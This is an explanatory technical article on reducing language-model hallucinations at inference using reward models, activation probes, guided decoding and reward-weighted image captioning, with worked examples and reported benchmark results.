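# Using reward signals at inference to reduce hallucination in language models

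## Rewards, probes and extra computation at inference

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution computed from the preceding text. This procedure doesn't check the text against the world, and the result often contains hallucinations, which are statements presented as fact that are false or unsupported. One family of remedies uses more computation at inference, the stage at which a finished model answers questions. The model produces several candidate texts or revises what it has written, and a learned score determines which version the reader gets. The score is called a "reward", a term from reinforcement learning, where the same score can also be used to train the model. How much these methods help depends on whether the model can produce a true version and whether the score can distinguish it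 from false ones.

### What counts as a hallucination

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), machine translation researchers first used the term for output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then applied it to any passage that the input document does not support, even if the passage is true. This older sense is now called contextual hallucination, which means a statement that contradicts or goes beyond a document or image the model was given. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the document gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding and the model answers 1998. The answer is correct, but it is still a contextual hallucination because it contradicts the document.

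*HalluLens* (2025) classifies hallucinations differently, using "intrinsic" for output inconsistent with the input and "extrinsic" for output inconsistent with the training data. Under this definition, a fact that has gone out of date since training does not count as a hallucination. In practice, the choice of definition determines what a checker needs. It can detect a contextual hallucination using only the document, but it needs an outside source, such as a web search, to check a claim about the world.

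### Claims, precision and recall

A long answer is rarely all true or all false. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, counted 4.4 pieces of information in the average ChatGPT sentence, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported pieces with unsupported ones. They therefore split each answer into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each. These are the claims of the later sections. With S supported claims and N unsupported ones, factual precision is

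precision = S / (S + N).

In 2023, human annotators found that Wikipedia supported 58% of the claims in biographies written by ChatGPT. This precision fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. Claims late in an answer were also supported less often than early ones. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) attributes the decline in long answers mainly to the model running out of facts, and less to early mistakes causing later ones.

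A model can raise its precision by writing less, or by declining to answer. Recall guards against this: it is the share of the facts an answer ought to contain that the answer does contain. The trouble is that nobody has a complete list of those facts for an open question. A common way round is to fix a number K of supported claims that a good answer should have. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, uses

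Recall@K = min(S / K, 1),

and combines it with precision in their harmonic mean, F1@K. The choice of K is a judgement about how long an answer should be, and the formula gives the same credit for a trivial fact as for a central one.

In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) build a list of facts for measuring recall by retrieving documents for each question and extracting facts from them. A language model rates each fact for relevance and salience, so that recall can give the important ones more weight. They conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall, but their figures are more mixed. GPT-4o-mini scored 33% precision and 7% recall on one set of prompts, while on another (LongFact) three of the six models tested had higher recall than precision. Most of the failed claims were "not supported" by the retrieved documents, and far fewer were contradicted by them,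 so part of the shortfall may be due to relevant documents the search missed.

### One sentence, three rewards

Suppose a model writes this about an invented person: "Elena Varga, a chemist born in Szeged in 1931, won the Lasker Award in 1974." The sentence contains four claims: her profession, birthplace, birth year and prize. If only the prize is false, precision is 3/4. If a good answer should have six supported claims, Recall@6 is 3/6 and F1@6 is 0.6.

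A reward model is a learned function that scores text without anyone looking up the facts each time. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes outcome reward models, which score an output as a whole, from process reward models, which score the steps within it. The survey means steps of reasoning, but in factual writing a process reward model can score individual claims instead. A feature-based reward uses the activations inside the model that processes the text, whereas the other two usually use the text itself.

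| Reward | What it scores | Invented scores for the Varga sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The whole sentence, from its text | 0.4 |
| Process | Each claim, from its text | chemist 0.9, Szeged 0.9, 1931 0.8, prize 0.2 |
| Feature-based | Each claim, from the model's activations | chemist 0.95, Szeged 0.90, 1931 0.70, prize 0.15 |

The score of 0.4 is enough to rank this sentence against another version of it, but it doesn't show that the prize is the problem. Scores for each claim do, which makes them the natural choice for a system that repairs answers. Feature-based rewards don't have to score single claims, though, because a classifier on activations can just as well score a whole answer.

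### How a probe works

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, an activation vector, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that reads some property off those numbers. The simplest kind is linear:

p = σ(w · h + b).

Here h is the activation vector, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only w and b and leaves the language model unchanged.

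Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) describe the standard method in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They asked a model questions with known answers, marked each response right or wrong, saved the activations, and trained a probe to predict from them whether the response was right. The probe's performance depended heavily on which token's activations it used. In the response "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the signal is strongest at "Hartford". For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on trivia questions, a probe at the answer tokens reached an AUC of 0.85, against 0.71 at the last token of the response.

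The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen false claim as more likely to be false than a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUC of 1.0. AUC does not measure calibration. If a probe is calibrated, about 70% of the claims to which it assigns a 70% chance of being false are false. Halving all of a calibrated probe's scores would make it miscalibrated without changing its AUC.

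A probe that flags every claim scoring above a threshold has its own precision and recall, which are easy to confuse with factual precision and recall. If 100 of 1,000 claims are false and the probe flags 120 claims, 80 of which are false, its precision is 80/120, or 67%, and its recall is 80/100, or 80%. Lowering the threshold catches more false claims but also flags more true ones.

A probe can also have a high AUC and still be no help in choosing between two answers to the same question. AUC is usually computed over claims pooled from many questions, so a probe can score well by separating hard questions from easy ones.

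### Where the score enters

One way to use a score at inference is best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N complete answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Guided decoding applies the score while the answer is being written. The model samples several short continuations, the system keeps the best, and the model writes on from there. This can stop an early mistake from shaping the rest of the answer, but the system has to score unfinished text.

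The remaining use is revision, in which the system has the model re-examine a claim when its score crosses a threshold. The model may produce a correction, which names the error and supplies a replacement fact ("she did not win the Lasker Award; her prize was ..."), or a retraction, which withdraws the claim without replacing it. The model can also sample several revisions, and the system can use a score to choose among them. An inline revision is added to the answer before the model continues writing, so the rest of the text can build on it.

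Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of number to change the model itself, which is called the policy. The policy samples several outputs, the reward function scores them, and an update to the policy's weights makes the high-scoring ones more likely. One common algorithm, GRPO, compares each output's score with the average for its group. The extra computation happens during training, and afterwards the model can generate a single answer and still benefit. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes RLFR, a system built at the company Goodfire that uses probe scores both in training and to choose among revisions.

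Best-of-N only needs a probe to rank the candidates correctly, while using a probe to trigger revision also requires a sensible threshold. All of these uses rely on a score that is sometimes wrong, so optimizing too hard for it can make answers worse, which is called overoptimization.

### The arithmetic of sampling

Drawing more candidates can help because it raises the chance that at least one is right. Suppose each candidate is right with probability 0.2, independently of the others. Eight candidates are all wrong with probability 0.8^8 = 0.17, so at least one is right with probability 0.83. With 32 candidates, that probability is above 0.999, so even a model that is usually wrong would seem almost certain to produce at least one right answer.

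But 0.83 is the chance that the batch contains at least one right answer, and the scorer still has to pick it. If the scorer picks a right answer in 60% of the batches that contain one, accuracy is 0.83 × 0.6, or about 0.50.

Independence is the weaker assumption, because an average of 0.2 can hide large differences between questions. If the model is right 40% of the time on half of the questions and never on the other half, where it lacks the facts, the average is still 0.2. The chance of at least one right answer among eight samples is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.6^8) = 0.49, and more samples cannot raise it above 0.5. If the model always gives the same answer to a given question, eight samples are no more likely than one to include a right answer. Guided decoding has the same limitation. *Lookback Lens* (2024) picks among eight candidate stretches of text, so it cannot repair an error when all eight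 are wrong.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measured how often sampling produces no right answer to choose from. It drew 1,000 answers per question from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. All 1,000 answers were wrong for 56% of the questions, although a randomly chosen answer was right 13.3% of the time. If every answer to every question had independently had that 13.3% chance of being right, 30 samples would have included a right answer for nearly 99% of the questions.

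| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding (always the likeliest next token) | 21.2% |
| Most frequent of 1,000 samples | 22.0% |
| Highest probe score among 1,000 samples | 23.7% |
| Perfect selector among 1,000 samples | 44.3% |
| Highest probe score, with the true answer added if missing | 32.0% |

The probe gained only 2.5 points over greedy decoding despite a thousandfold increase in sampling, about a ninth of the 23 points that a perfect selector would have gained. Orgad and colleagues had seen much larger gains when a probe chose among 30 answers, 30 to 40 points in some cases, but on particular kinds of question, such as those the model mostly got wrong and occasionally got right. The probe added almost nothing on questions the model already mostly got right.

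### Checking against answering

When the true answer is added to the candidates, as in the last row of the table, the probe often picks it, although the model had failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked a true answer that the model had never produced above every wrong candidate. Asked who makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Google's Gemma model put 76% of its probability on BMW, which makes an engine also called the B58. It never sampled "Volvo Buses", which the probe ranked first.

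Recognizing a correct answer is plausibly easier than producing one. To produce the right name, a model has to give it a decent share of probability among all the names it could write, whereas a checker is given the name and only has to judge whether it fits the question. Some of this advantage is visible without a probe. Gekhman and colleagues asked the model whether each candidate answer was correct and ranked the candidates by the probability of "True". In every setting, this worked better than ranking them by the model's probability of writing each answer. The probe did better still, beating the best output-based score by 40% on average, with margins from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The score was the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, that were ranked in the right order.

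Much of the information that a probe finds inside a model can also be available in the model's output scores. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested whether a 0.6-billion-parameter model could judge if conclusions followed from premises. The model answered YES to all 1,200 problems, although half of the conclusions did not follow. A probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, but the model's raw output scores for YES and NO already separated them with an AUC of 0.89. The scores for YES were too high overall, and moving one threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. At 8 billion parameters, the probe's lead over the output scores shrank to 0.008.

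They also found that when the models wrote their own conclusions, ten surface features of the text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did, since wrong answers tended to be fragments. So a probe that seems to detect falsehood may instead be detecting sloppy writing.

These experiments used synthetic tasks and small models. The threshold explanation also does not apply to the results of Gekhman and colleagues, because they compared rankings, and changing a threshold does not change a ranking. Their candidate answers were short names, which have fewer surface features that could reveal whether they are correct. There is therefore still a case that activations contain some extra information, but a probe should outperform the model's own output scores and a few simple text features before anyone concludes that it captures more than they do.

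Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that activations mostly reflect whether the model is recalling something, regardless of whether it is true. A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" is drawing on a real and strong association, the same one that lets it correctly complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of". On Llama, detectors separated errors of this kind from correct answers with AUCs of only 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for errors with no such association behind them. These association-driven errors made up 16% of all errors, and closer to 30% for the most popular subjects, which are presumably the ones people ask about most. Orgad and colleagues also found that a probe trained on one task rarely beat simple output scores on a task that required a different skill.

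Errors that a model repeats are hard to fix by sampling, because more candidates bring more copies of the same mistake. Probes also seem to be weak on these errors. Orgad and colleagues trained probes to recognize different patterns of error. Probes for questions on which the model kept giving one wrong answer reached AUCs of 0.59 to 0.67, compared with 0.84 to 0.90 for questions on which its answers varied widely.

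## Choosing the next words with a classifier on internal signals

*Lookback Lens*, an early example of guided decoding, targets contextual hallucinations. Its score comes from a linear classifier on the model's attention weights.

### The lookback ratio

Each layer of a language model contains a number of attention heads. When the model is about to write a token, every head spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens so far, and these weights determine how much information the head takes from each of them. For one head, let A(context) be its average weight on the tokens of the prompt, which includes the document, and let A(new) be its average weight on the tokens the model has written itself. The lookback ratio is

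LR = A(context) / (A(context) + A(new)).

Both terms are averages per token, so a document's length alone doesn't raise the ratio. If a head puts 60% of its weight on a 900-token prompt and 40% on the 100 tokens written so far, the averages are 0.00067 and 0.004, and the ratio is 0.14. A head that weighted every token equally would have a ratio of 0.5.

The ratio was based on the idea that a model hallucinates more when it attends less to the document. This held for only some heads. For others, a lower ratio was associated with true text, perhaps because those heads keep the answer consistent with itself. The classifier therefore uses all 1,024 heads of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the main model in the experiments. It works like the linear probe described earlier, but takes the 1,024 ratios as input instead of the activation vector.

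The classifier was trained on labelled examples. Llama wrote 1,000 news summaries and answered 2,655 questions with the relevant documents in the prompt, and GPT-4o marked the passages that the source documents did not support. In a check on 70 summaries, human annotators disagreed with GPT-4o on two.

### The decoding loop

With the settings used in the main experiments, the system builds an answer as follows:

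1. The model samples eight candidate chunks of eight tokens each, all continuing the same text.
2. For each chunk, the system averages every head's ratio over the eight tokens.
3. The classifier turns these averages into a probability that the chunk is factual.
4. The system appends the chunk with the highest probability and returns to step 1, until the answer ends or reaches its maximum length.

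The classifier cannot rank candidates for a single next token. The heads compute their weights from the text before the choice, so the ratios are identical whether the next token is "Paris" or "Rome". The choice only affects the ratios at later steps, when the heads process the chosen token. Different eight-token chunks produce different attention patterns, so the classifier can compare them.

Fixed windows make the classifier's task harder, though, because they can mix true and false content. A classifier trained on question answering separated true from false passages in summaries with an AUC of 0.85 when each passage was entirely true or entirely false. The decoder has to work with windows, and on windows of eight tokens the AUC fell to 0.66.

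Even this weak classifier reduced hallucination in summaries. On 1,000 articles from XSum, a collection of BBC news, it raised the share of summaries without a hallucination from 49.0% with greedy decoding to 58.6%. Classifiers trained on hidden states (the activation vectors) did not improve the XSum result when used in the same loop. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the attention-based classifier raised the score from 71.2% to 74.2%. The hidden-state classifiers reached 73.0% to 73.9%, so most of that gain doesn't depend on attention.

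A text-based entailment model, which tests whether one text follows from another, did as well as the attention classifier on both tasks. The entailment model was trained on about 731,000 examples and the attention classifier used in these tests on 1,000 summaries, so the advantage of attention here is mostly that it needs fewer labeled examples. All scores come from single runs, and GPT-4o both supplied the training labels and graded the XSum summaries.

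### Moving the classifier to another model

The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 has 1,600 heads, with no known correspondence to the 1,024 heads of the smaller model. *Lookback Lens* therefore used a linear regression to reconstruct the small model's ratios from the large model's ratios on the same texts. This requires no new labels, but the regression must be fitted separately for each new model. A classifier trained on the 7B model's summaries and tested on the 13B model's question answering reached an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.84 for one trained on the 13B model's own summaries. In guided decoding, the transferred classifier improved the larger model's XSum score by 3.2 points, but changing both the model and the task gave no significant improvement.

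These two models belong to the same family, so the result is weak evidence about unrelated models. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers of 32 heads, but in *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) found that the two models' lookback ratios for the same hallucinated token were practically uncorrelated across matching head positions (r = 0.04). They also tried matching up the heads of different models before training a detector, but this worked less well than a network designed to ignore the order of the heads.

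*AggTruth* (2025) raises a different concern, that the ratio may shift when the system's standing instructions or the user's question changes, because it covers the whole prompt. The method has still worked as a detector, reaching an AUC of 0.84 in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), which used Qwen3-14B as a stand-in for the models under test.

### Scoring each candidate token

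Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, describe a decoder called DESCAPE that does score single tokens. Its signal measures how much a candidate token depends on one group of layers:

δ(v) = log p(v) − log p_off(v).

Here p(v) is the model's probability for token v, and p_off(v) is that probability when the system sets the outputs of the MLP blocks in seven consecutive layers to zero. MLP blocks process each token separately, and earlier research had linked them to recalling facts. A δ of 3 means switching off these blocks divides the token's probability by about 20.

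Ryu and colleagues chose the layers by testing five overlapping spans on trivia questions that the model had answered correctly. They kept the span whose removal most damaged the right answers, which was layers 12 to 18 in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and layers 20 to 26 in Mistral-7B.

The signal was near zero for function words such as "the" and higher for names and numbers. In wrong answers, hallucinated tokens had extreme values more often than other tokens, and DESCAPE treats these values as a warning. The comparison is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it appears to pool all types of token. False passages probably contain more names and numbers than the text around them, which alone would raise their values. Ryu and colleagues say that δ is not a label for truth.

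Computing δ directly would require a second pass through the model at every step, so DESCAPE uses a small neural network trained to predict it. This probe takes two inputs, the activation vector at the last of the seven layers and the candidate token's embedding, which is the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. Because the embedding differs between candidates that share the same activation vector, DESCAPE can distinguish "Paris" from "Rome" before either is part of the text, which the attention classifier cannot do.

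The predicted values feed into beam search, a procedure that keeps several partial answers (five here), extends each with its likeliest next tokens, and retains the five with the highest total log probability. DESCAPE adjusts each candidate's score according to the zone its predicted signal falls in:

| Zone | Predicted signal | Change to the candidate's score |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Below 0.5 | None |
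| Factual | From 0.5 to just under 3.0 | +0.3 |
| Risk | 3.0 or more | −0.5 × (signal − 3.0) |

One of the test questions asks which country in Northern Europe has had the best results in the PISA school tests since 2015. Suppose the model gives "Finland" a probability of 0.5 and "Estonia", the correct answer, 0.3. Their log probabilities are −0.69 and −1.20, so "Finland" leads. If the probe predicts 5.0 for "Finland" and 2.0 for "Estonia", the penalty lowers "Finland" to −1.69 and the bonus raises "Estonia" to −0.90. (The numbers are invented, but DESCAPE did switch from Finland to Estonia on this question.)

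### DESCAPE against plain beam search

The table gives scores in percent, with plain beam search first and DESCAPE second.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (truthful × informative) | 44.9 → 48.5 | 42.6 → 43.4 | 41.5 → 42.2 |
| FreshQA (relaxed grading) | 33.8 → 33.2 | 32.8 → 34.8 | 33.7 → 31.3 |
| Biographies (factual precision) | 44.9 → 67.2 | 48.2 → 47.9 | 41.4 → 40.8 |
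| Natural Questions (exact match) | 7.7 → 1.8 | 0.4 → 0.5 | 8.0 → 8.0 |
| TriviaQA (exact match) | 53.6 → 39.8 | 41.2 → 41.2 | 48.4 → 49.6 |

Most of the differences for Mistral and Qwen are small. Llama has the largest gain and the largest losses. Its improvement on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, came entirely from more informative answers, because the share of truthful answers fell from 63.6% to 62.0%.

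The losses on short questions are partly due to answer format. With DESCAPE, Llama's answers to Natural Questions averaged 44 tokens, compared with 10 for beam search, and exact match counts a correct name inside a longer sentence as wrong. Under a softer rule that accepts the right name anywhere in the answer, DESCAPE beat beam search on one of the two short-answer sets (49.6% against 43.9%) and trailed it on the other (75.8% against 77.3%). That rule favours long answers, which have more room for the right name to appear.

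Much of the 22-point gain on biographies probably comes from something other than the signal. In a trial on 100 samples, the same search scored 57.8% with the penalty and bonus switched off and 61.6% with both switched on, a difference of about 4 points. Two runs of the same configuration on 100 TruthfulQA questions scored 52.8% and 48.2%, so differences of a point or less in the table may well be noise.

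A further test casts doubt on the theory behind DESCAPE. When Ryu and colleagues replaced the probe's prediction with the real signal, the combined TruthfulQA score did not improve for any of the three models, and for Llama it fell from 48.5% to 46.7%. If the dependence on those seven layers were what mattered, measuring it exactly should work at least as well as approximating it.

### A larger model as the monitor

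To catch errors that a model makes with high confidence, Chang, Cao and Lin (2025), in *Monitoring Decoding*, take the score from a second, larger model of the same family. Llama-2-70B monitors Llama-2-7B, for instance, and Gemma-2-27B monitors Gemma-2-2B. No classifier is involved. For each group of three new tokens, the system computes

r = Σ w × p_large(token) / p_small(token),

where the weights w are slightly higher for earlier tokens. A token that the small model writes with a probability of 0.9 and the large model rates at 0.2 contributes a ratio of only 0.22. If r is too low relative to the sum of the weights, the system rejects the group.

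The system then rebuilds the rejected tokens one position at a time. At each position, it tries the small model's two most likely tokens and keeps the two partial sequences with the highest ratios. After three positions, the better sequence replaces the rejected one. The system resampled between 10% and 39% of tokens, depending on the model and task.

The gains over greedy decoding were larger and more consistent than DESCAPE's. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 72.4% to 80.8% for Llama-3-8B and from 54.0% to 64.6% for Gemma-2-2B. On GSM8K, which contains school math problems, Gemma went from 60.9% to 79.9%. But Chang and colleagues don't report how well the large models do alone. A model with ten times as many parameters presumably knows more facts, and anyone who can run it could let it answer instead. Without that baseline, the results show that some of the larger model's knowledge reaches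 the smaller model's answers, but not that the method is worth the computation.

### Costs and requirements

| | *Lookback Lens* | DESCAPE | Monitoring Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it scores | Chunks of eight tokens | Each candidate token | Groups of three tokens, then single tokens where it rejects a group |
| Access to the model | Attention weights | Activations, embeddings and the ability to switch off layers | Token probabilities |
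| Labels | One to two thousand answers with false passages marked | None for the probe, but trivia questions with known answers to find the layers | None |
| Second model | Only to produce labels | None | A larger model, throughout generation |
| Cost | Eight sampled tokens for each one kept | 1.10 times greedy decoding, per token | 5.7 times greedy decoding, per token |

The times were measured on different hardware, so they are only roughly comparable. *Lookback Lens* reports 20 to 30 seconds per answer for the 7B model, but no time per token. Generating eight chunks takes eight times the computation, but they can run in parallel, so the delay need not be eight times as long.

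DESCAPE's low time per token depends on a rule that ends the search once a finished answer outscores all the unfinished ones. Without the rule, the time per token in the 100-sample trial rose from 27.5 to 56.1 milliseconds, compared with about 25 for greedy decoding. The figure for Monitoring Decoding is uncertain because Chang and colleagues report both 114 milliseconds per token and 19 tokens per second, which would mean about 53 milliseconds per token. On either figure, it was faster than the methods they tested that sample or rewrite whole answers, which took 9 to 16 times as long as greedy decoding.

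*COMPASS* (2025) uses attention without sampling several chunks. During a single pass, a feedback controller adjusts the attention heads in response to how much the model is relying on the document. This avoids generating text that would be discarded, but it changes the model's computation instead of choosing among its outputs.

### Tokens or chunks

Token-level guidance can act before a false name enters the text, and it doesn't spend compute on continuations that the system discards. But it has to score each token without access to the text that follows. "Born in 1931" may be true of one chemist and false of another, so no score for the token "1931" can be reliable if the chemist hasn't been identified yet. A long name may also take several tokens, of which only the first involves a real choice.

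A chunk contains more of the claim, although its boundaries are arbitrary. The best length seems to depend on the task. In the *Lookback Lens* experiments, four-token chunks scored highest on Natural Questions (75.4%), where the answers are short. On XSum, the scores were 53.2% with four tokens, 58.6% with eight and 57.7% with sixteen. The experiments tested only a few settings, each in a single run, but it makes sense for the chunk to be about as long as the statement being tested.

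Some decoders combine the two. *Token-Guard* (2026) scores candidate tokens from their hidden states, joins those that pass into segments, and then scores the segments. The decoder of Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues (2026), in *Listen to the Layers*, writes greedily wherever one token is clearly the likeliest. Where several tokens have similar probabilities, it lets the model continue from each of them and compares the resulting spans by

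log p(span) − α × disagreement,

where α sets the strength of the penalty. The disagreement is the average change in the span's representation from one middle layer to the next. It requires no training and no labels. A refined version, which penalizes unlikely spans more heavily, raised Llama-3.1-8B's combined score on TruthfulQA by 12.4 points over greedy decoding, but by only 1.6 points over the strongest rival decoder. Because this decoder only steps in where the model is undecided, a false name that the model writes with near certainty goes through unchecked.

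### What guidance cannot reach

All of these decoders can only choose among continuations that the model proposes, and they consider few of them. DESCAPE considers twelve next tokens for each partial answer, and Monitoring Decoding normally considers two. The larger model in Monitoring Decoding can reject a false name, but the replacement has to come from the smaller model's candidates. DESCAPE doesn't distinguish between a model that lacks a fact and one that has it but is about to write something else, and Ryu and colleagues designed it mainly for the second case.

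The decoders also cannot revise earlier text. Once the attention classifier has picked a chunk, that chunk stays in the answer, and Monitoring Decoding can replace only the three tokens it is currently checking. Beam search can drop a partial answer with an early mistake in favor of one of the other four, but it cannot remove a mistake that all five share. Correcting a date after a later sentence shows it was wrong requires a method that revises text already written, as Goodfire's RLFR does. Guided decoding also works when the source is an image instead of a document, and there the system can use rewards for both coverage and accuracy.

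## Describing images with one reward for accuracy and one for coverage

A vision-language model takes an image as well as text and can describe what the image shows. Describing an object that isn't in the image is a contextual hallucination. This kind is easier to measure than most because some image collections list the objects in each picture. Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, present MRGD, a guided decoder for this task. Like the text decoders of the last section, it chooses among continuations the model proposes, but it uses two rewards. One favours captions without invented objects, and the other favours captions that mention the objects present. The user can change the balance between them for each request.

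### Building the two rewards

The reward against invented objects, r_hal, is a trained reward model. Mañas and colleagues started from PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, and added a linear layer that turns its output at the last token into a single score. They collected about 40,000 pairs of responses to the same image, one with hallucinations and a preferred one without, and trained on 80% of them. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, training minimizes

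−log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)) + (r(y⁺) − 1)² + r(y⁻)².

The first term pushes the preferred response's score above the rejected one's. The other two pull those scores towards 1 and 0 respectively, which keeps r_hal on roughly the same scale as the second reward. The trained model ranked 82% of the held-out pairs correctly, but only 68% of 5,000 pairs from a dataset it had not been trained on.

The coverage reward, r_rec, needs no training. An object detector lists the objects in the image, and a part-of-speech tagger picks out the nouns in the caption. A word-embedding model then compares the two lists, and a noun counts as a match if its similarity to any detected object exceeds 0.5. The reward is

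r_rec = matching nouns / detected objects.

This is a rough estimate of recall. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects, the detector found 56% of the objects, and 63% of its detections were correct. The reward can therefore give credit for an object that the detector reported by mistake, and none for a real object that it missed. The formula also counts nouns rather than the objects they match, so "dog" and "puppy" could both earn credit for the same dog.

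### How the weight changes the winner

MRGD adds the two rewards together:

s = w · r_hal + (1 − w) · r_rec.

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. At w = 1 only r_hal counts, and at w = 0 only r_rec does. Suppose the detector finds a dog, a bench, a woman, a bicycle and a tree, and the model proposes two captions (the r_hal scores are invented):

| Candidate | r_hal | r_rec | s at w = 0.5 | s at w = 0.75 |
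|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A dog lies beside a bench." | 0.9 | 2/5 = 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.775 |
| "A dog lies beside a bench, where a woman sits with a bicycle and a kite." | 0.6 | 4/5 = 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The second caption names four of the five objects but also includes a kite that isn't in the image. It scores higher than the first caption at w = 0.5 and lower at w = 0.75, and the two tie at w = 4/7, or about 0.57. Because the score is a sum, enough extra coverage can outweigh an invented object at any w below 1.

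### Searching sentence by sentence

MRGD uses the same loop as the attention-based text decoder, but with whole sentences instead of eight-token chunks. At each step, the model samples several candidate sentences (30 in the main experiments), and the system keeps the one that gives the highest score s when added to the caption so far.

The system waits for the end of a sentence before scoring a candidate because r_hal also depends on how well formed the text is. A candidate that breaks off in the middle of a word could get a low score even though it is accurate. Waiting also makes it less likely that a claim is cut in half.

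Scoring only complete captions would turn the method into best-of-N, which uses samples less efficiently. On COCO, MRGD with five candidates per sentence produced fewer invented objects than best-of-N with 30 captions. To see why, suppose a caption has five sentences, each error-free with probability 0.5, and the scorer is perfect. A complete caption is then error-free with probability 1/32, so a batch of 30 contains at least one error-free caption 61% of the time. Choosing among five candidates for each sentence gives an error-free caption 85% of the time, with a sixth as many sampled sentences.

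### The measured trade-off

The main tests ran LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model, on 5,000 COCO images and about 1,000 from AMBER, a hallucination benchmark. In the table, "invented" is the share of objects mentioned in the caption that are not in the image, and "covered" is the share of the image's listed objects that the caption mentions.

| Decoding | COCO invented | COCO covered | AMBER invented | AMBER covered |
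|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 15.1% | 81.3% | 7.6% | 49.3% |
| MRGD, w = 1 | 4.5% | 76.0% | 3.4% | 52.4% |
| MRGD, w = 0.75 | 4.8% | 76.8% | 3.2% | 56.7% |
| MRGD, w = 0.5 | 5.3% | 78.6% | 4.4% | 60.8% |
| MRGD, w = 0.25 | 7.7% | 81.6% | 6.5% | 63.8% |
| MRGD, w = 0 | 24.2% | 85.2% | 14.8% | 64.3% |

With the accuracy reward alone, the share of invented objects on COCO fell by 70%, and coverage fell by 5 points even though the captions were about 6% longer than the greedy ones. On AMBER, coverage rose even at w = 1, so an accuracy reward doesn't always reduce coverage.

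One published example shows an otter examining two frisbees. The greedy caption calls the animal a brown bear. At w = 1, the caption names the otter but calls the frisbees "two circular objects", which is safe but less informative. At w = 0, the caption names both the otter and the frisbees but adds a boat that isn't there.

The best weight depends on the images. On COCO, w had to be about 0.25 to reduce invented objects without losing coverage, but on AMBER it could be 1. Mañas and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of objects per image. In a sample of images, the detector found 21.4 objects per COCO image and 9.9 per AMBER image, so one more matching noun adds about 0.05 to r_rec on COCO and 0.10 on AMBER.

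More samples improved both accuracy and coverage. At w = 1 on COCO, the invented share fell to 5.8% with ten candidates per sentence and to 4.5% with 30. The average time per caption was 1.4 seconds for greedy decoding, 6.8 seconds with ten candidates and 14.8 seconds with 30. Ten candidates achieved almost 90% of the reduction seen with 30, in less than half the time.

The gains were smaller on Llama-3.2-Vision, whose developers had already trained it to hallucinate less. At w = 0.5, its invented share on COCO fell from 5.8% to 4.8% with no change in coverage.

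### Predicting how a caption will continue

MRGD judges the text written so far, but a sentence can be accurate and still lead the model into a poor continuation. *Dual-Stage Value-Guided Inference* tackles this with a value model, which predicts the quality of what is still to come. Deria, Dukre and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Stage Value-Guided Inference with Margin-Based Reward Adjustment*, call their system ViMaR. They trained its value model V on 732,000 pairs of consecutive sentences, each with its image, towards the target

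target for V(sentence) = r(sentence) + γ · V(next sentence).

Here r measures how well the sentence matches the image according to CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in the same space, and γ discounts later rewards. A sentence gets a high value if it fits the image and tends to precede other sentences that do. Most of the rewards are positive, so their sum also grows with the number of sentences still to come, which probably favours fuller captions.

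Deria and colleagues also describe a penalty for sentences whose CLIP similarity is below 0.16, roughly the lowest 17% of their data. Their printed formula gives these sentences a reward of 0.16 minus the similarity, which is positive and largest for the worst matches, so the sign is presumably a misprint.

At inference, ViMaR first samples 30 complete captions at five temperatures (settings for how random the sampling is) and keeps the one with the highest value. It then looks for weakly supported passages and overlooked parts of the image, samples new sentences for those places, and again keeps the ones with the highest value. The results on 500 COCO images were as follows, with LLaVA-Next-Mistral-7B as the captioning model:

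| Decoding | Captions with an invented object | Invented share of objects | Time per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 32.4% | 5.9% | 62 s |
| Best of 30, chosen by GPT-4o | 27.1% | 5.2% | 668 s |
| CLIP similarity at each sentence | 28.4% | 5.5% | 286 s |
| VisVM, an earlier value model, at each sentence | 26.2% | 4.6% | 462 s |
| ViMaR | 23.1% | 4.1% | 108 s |

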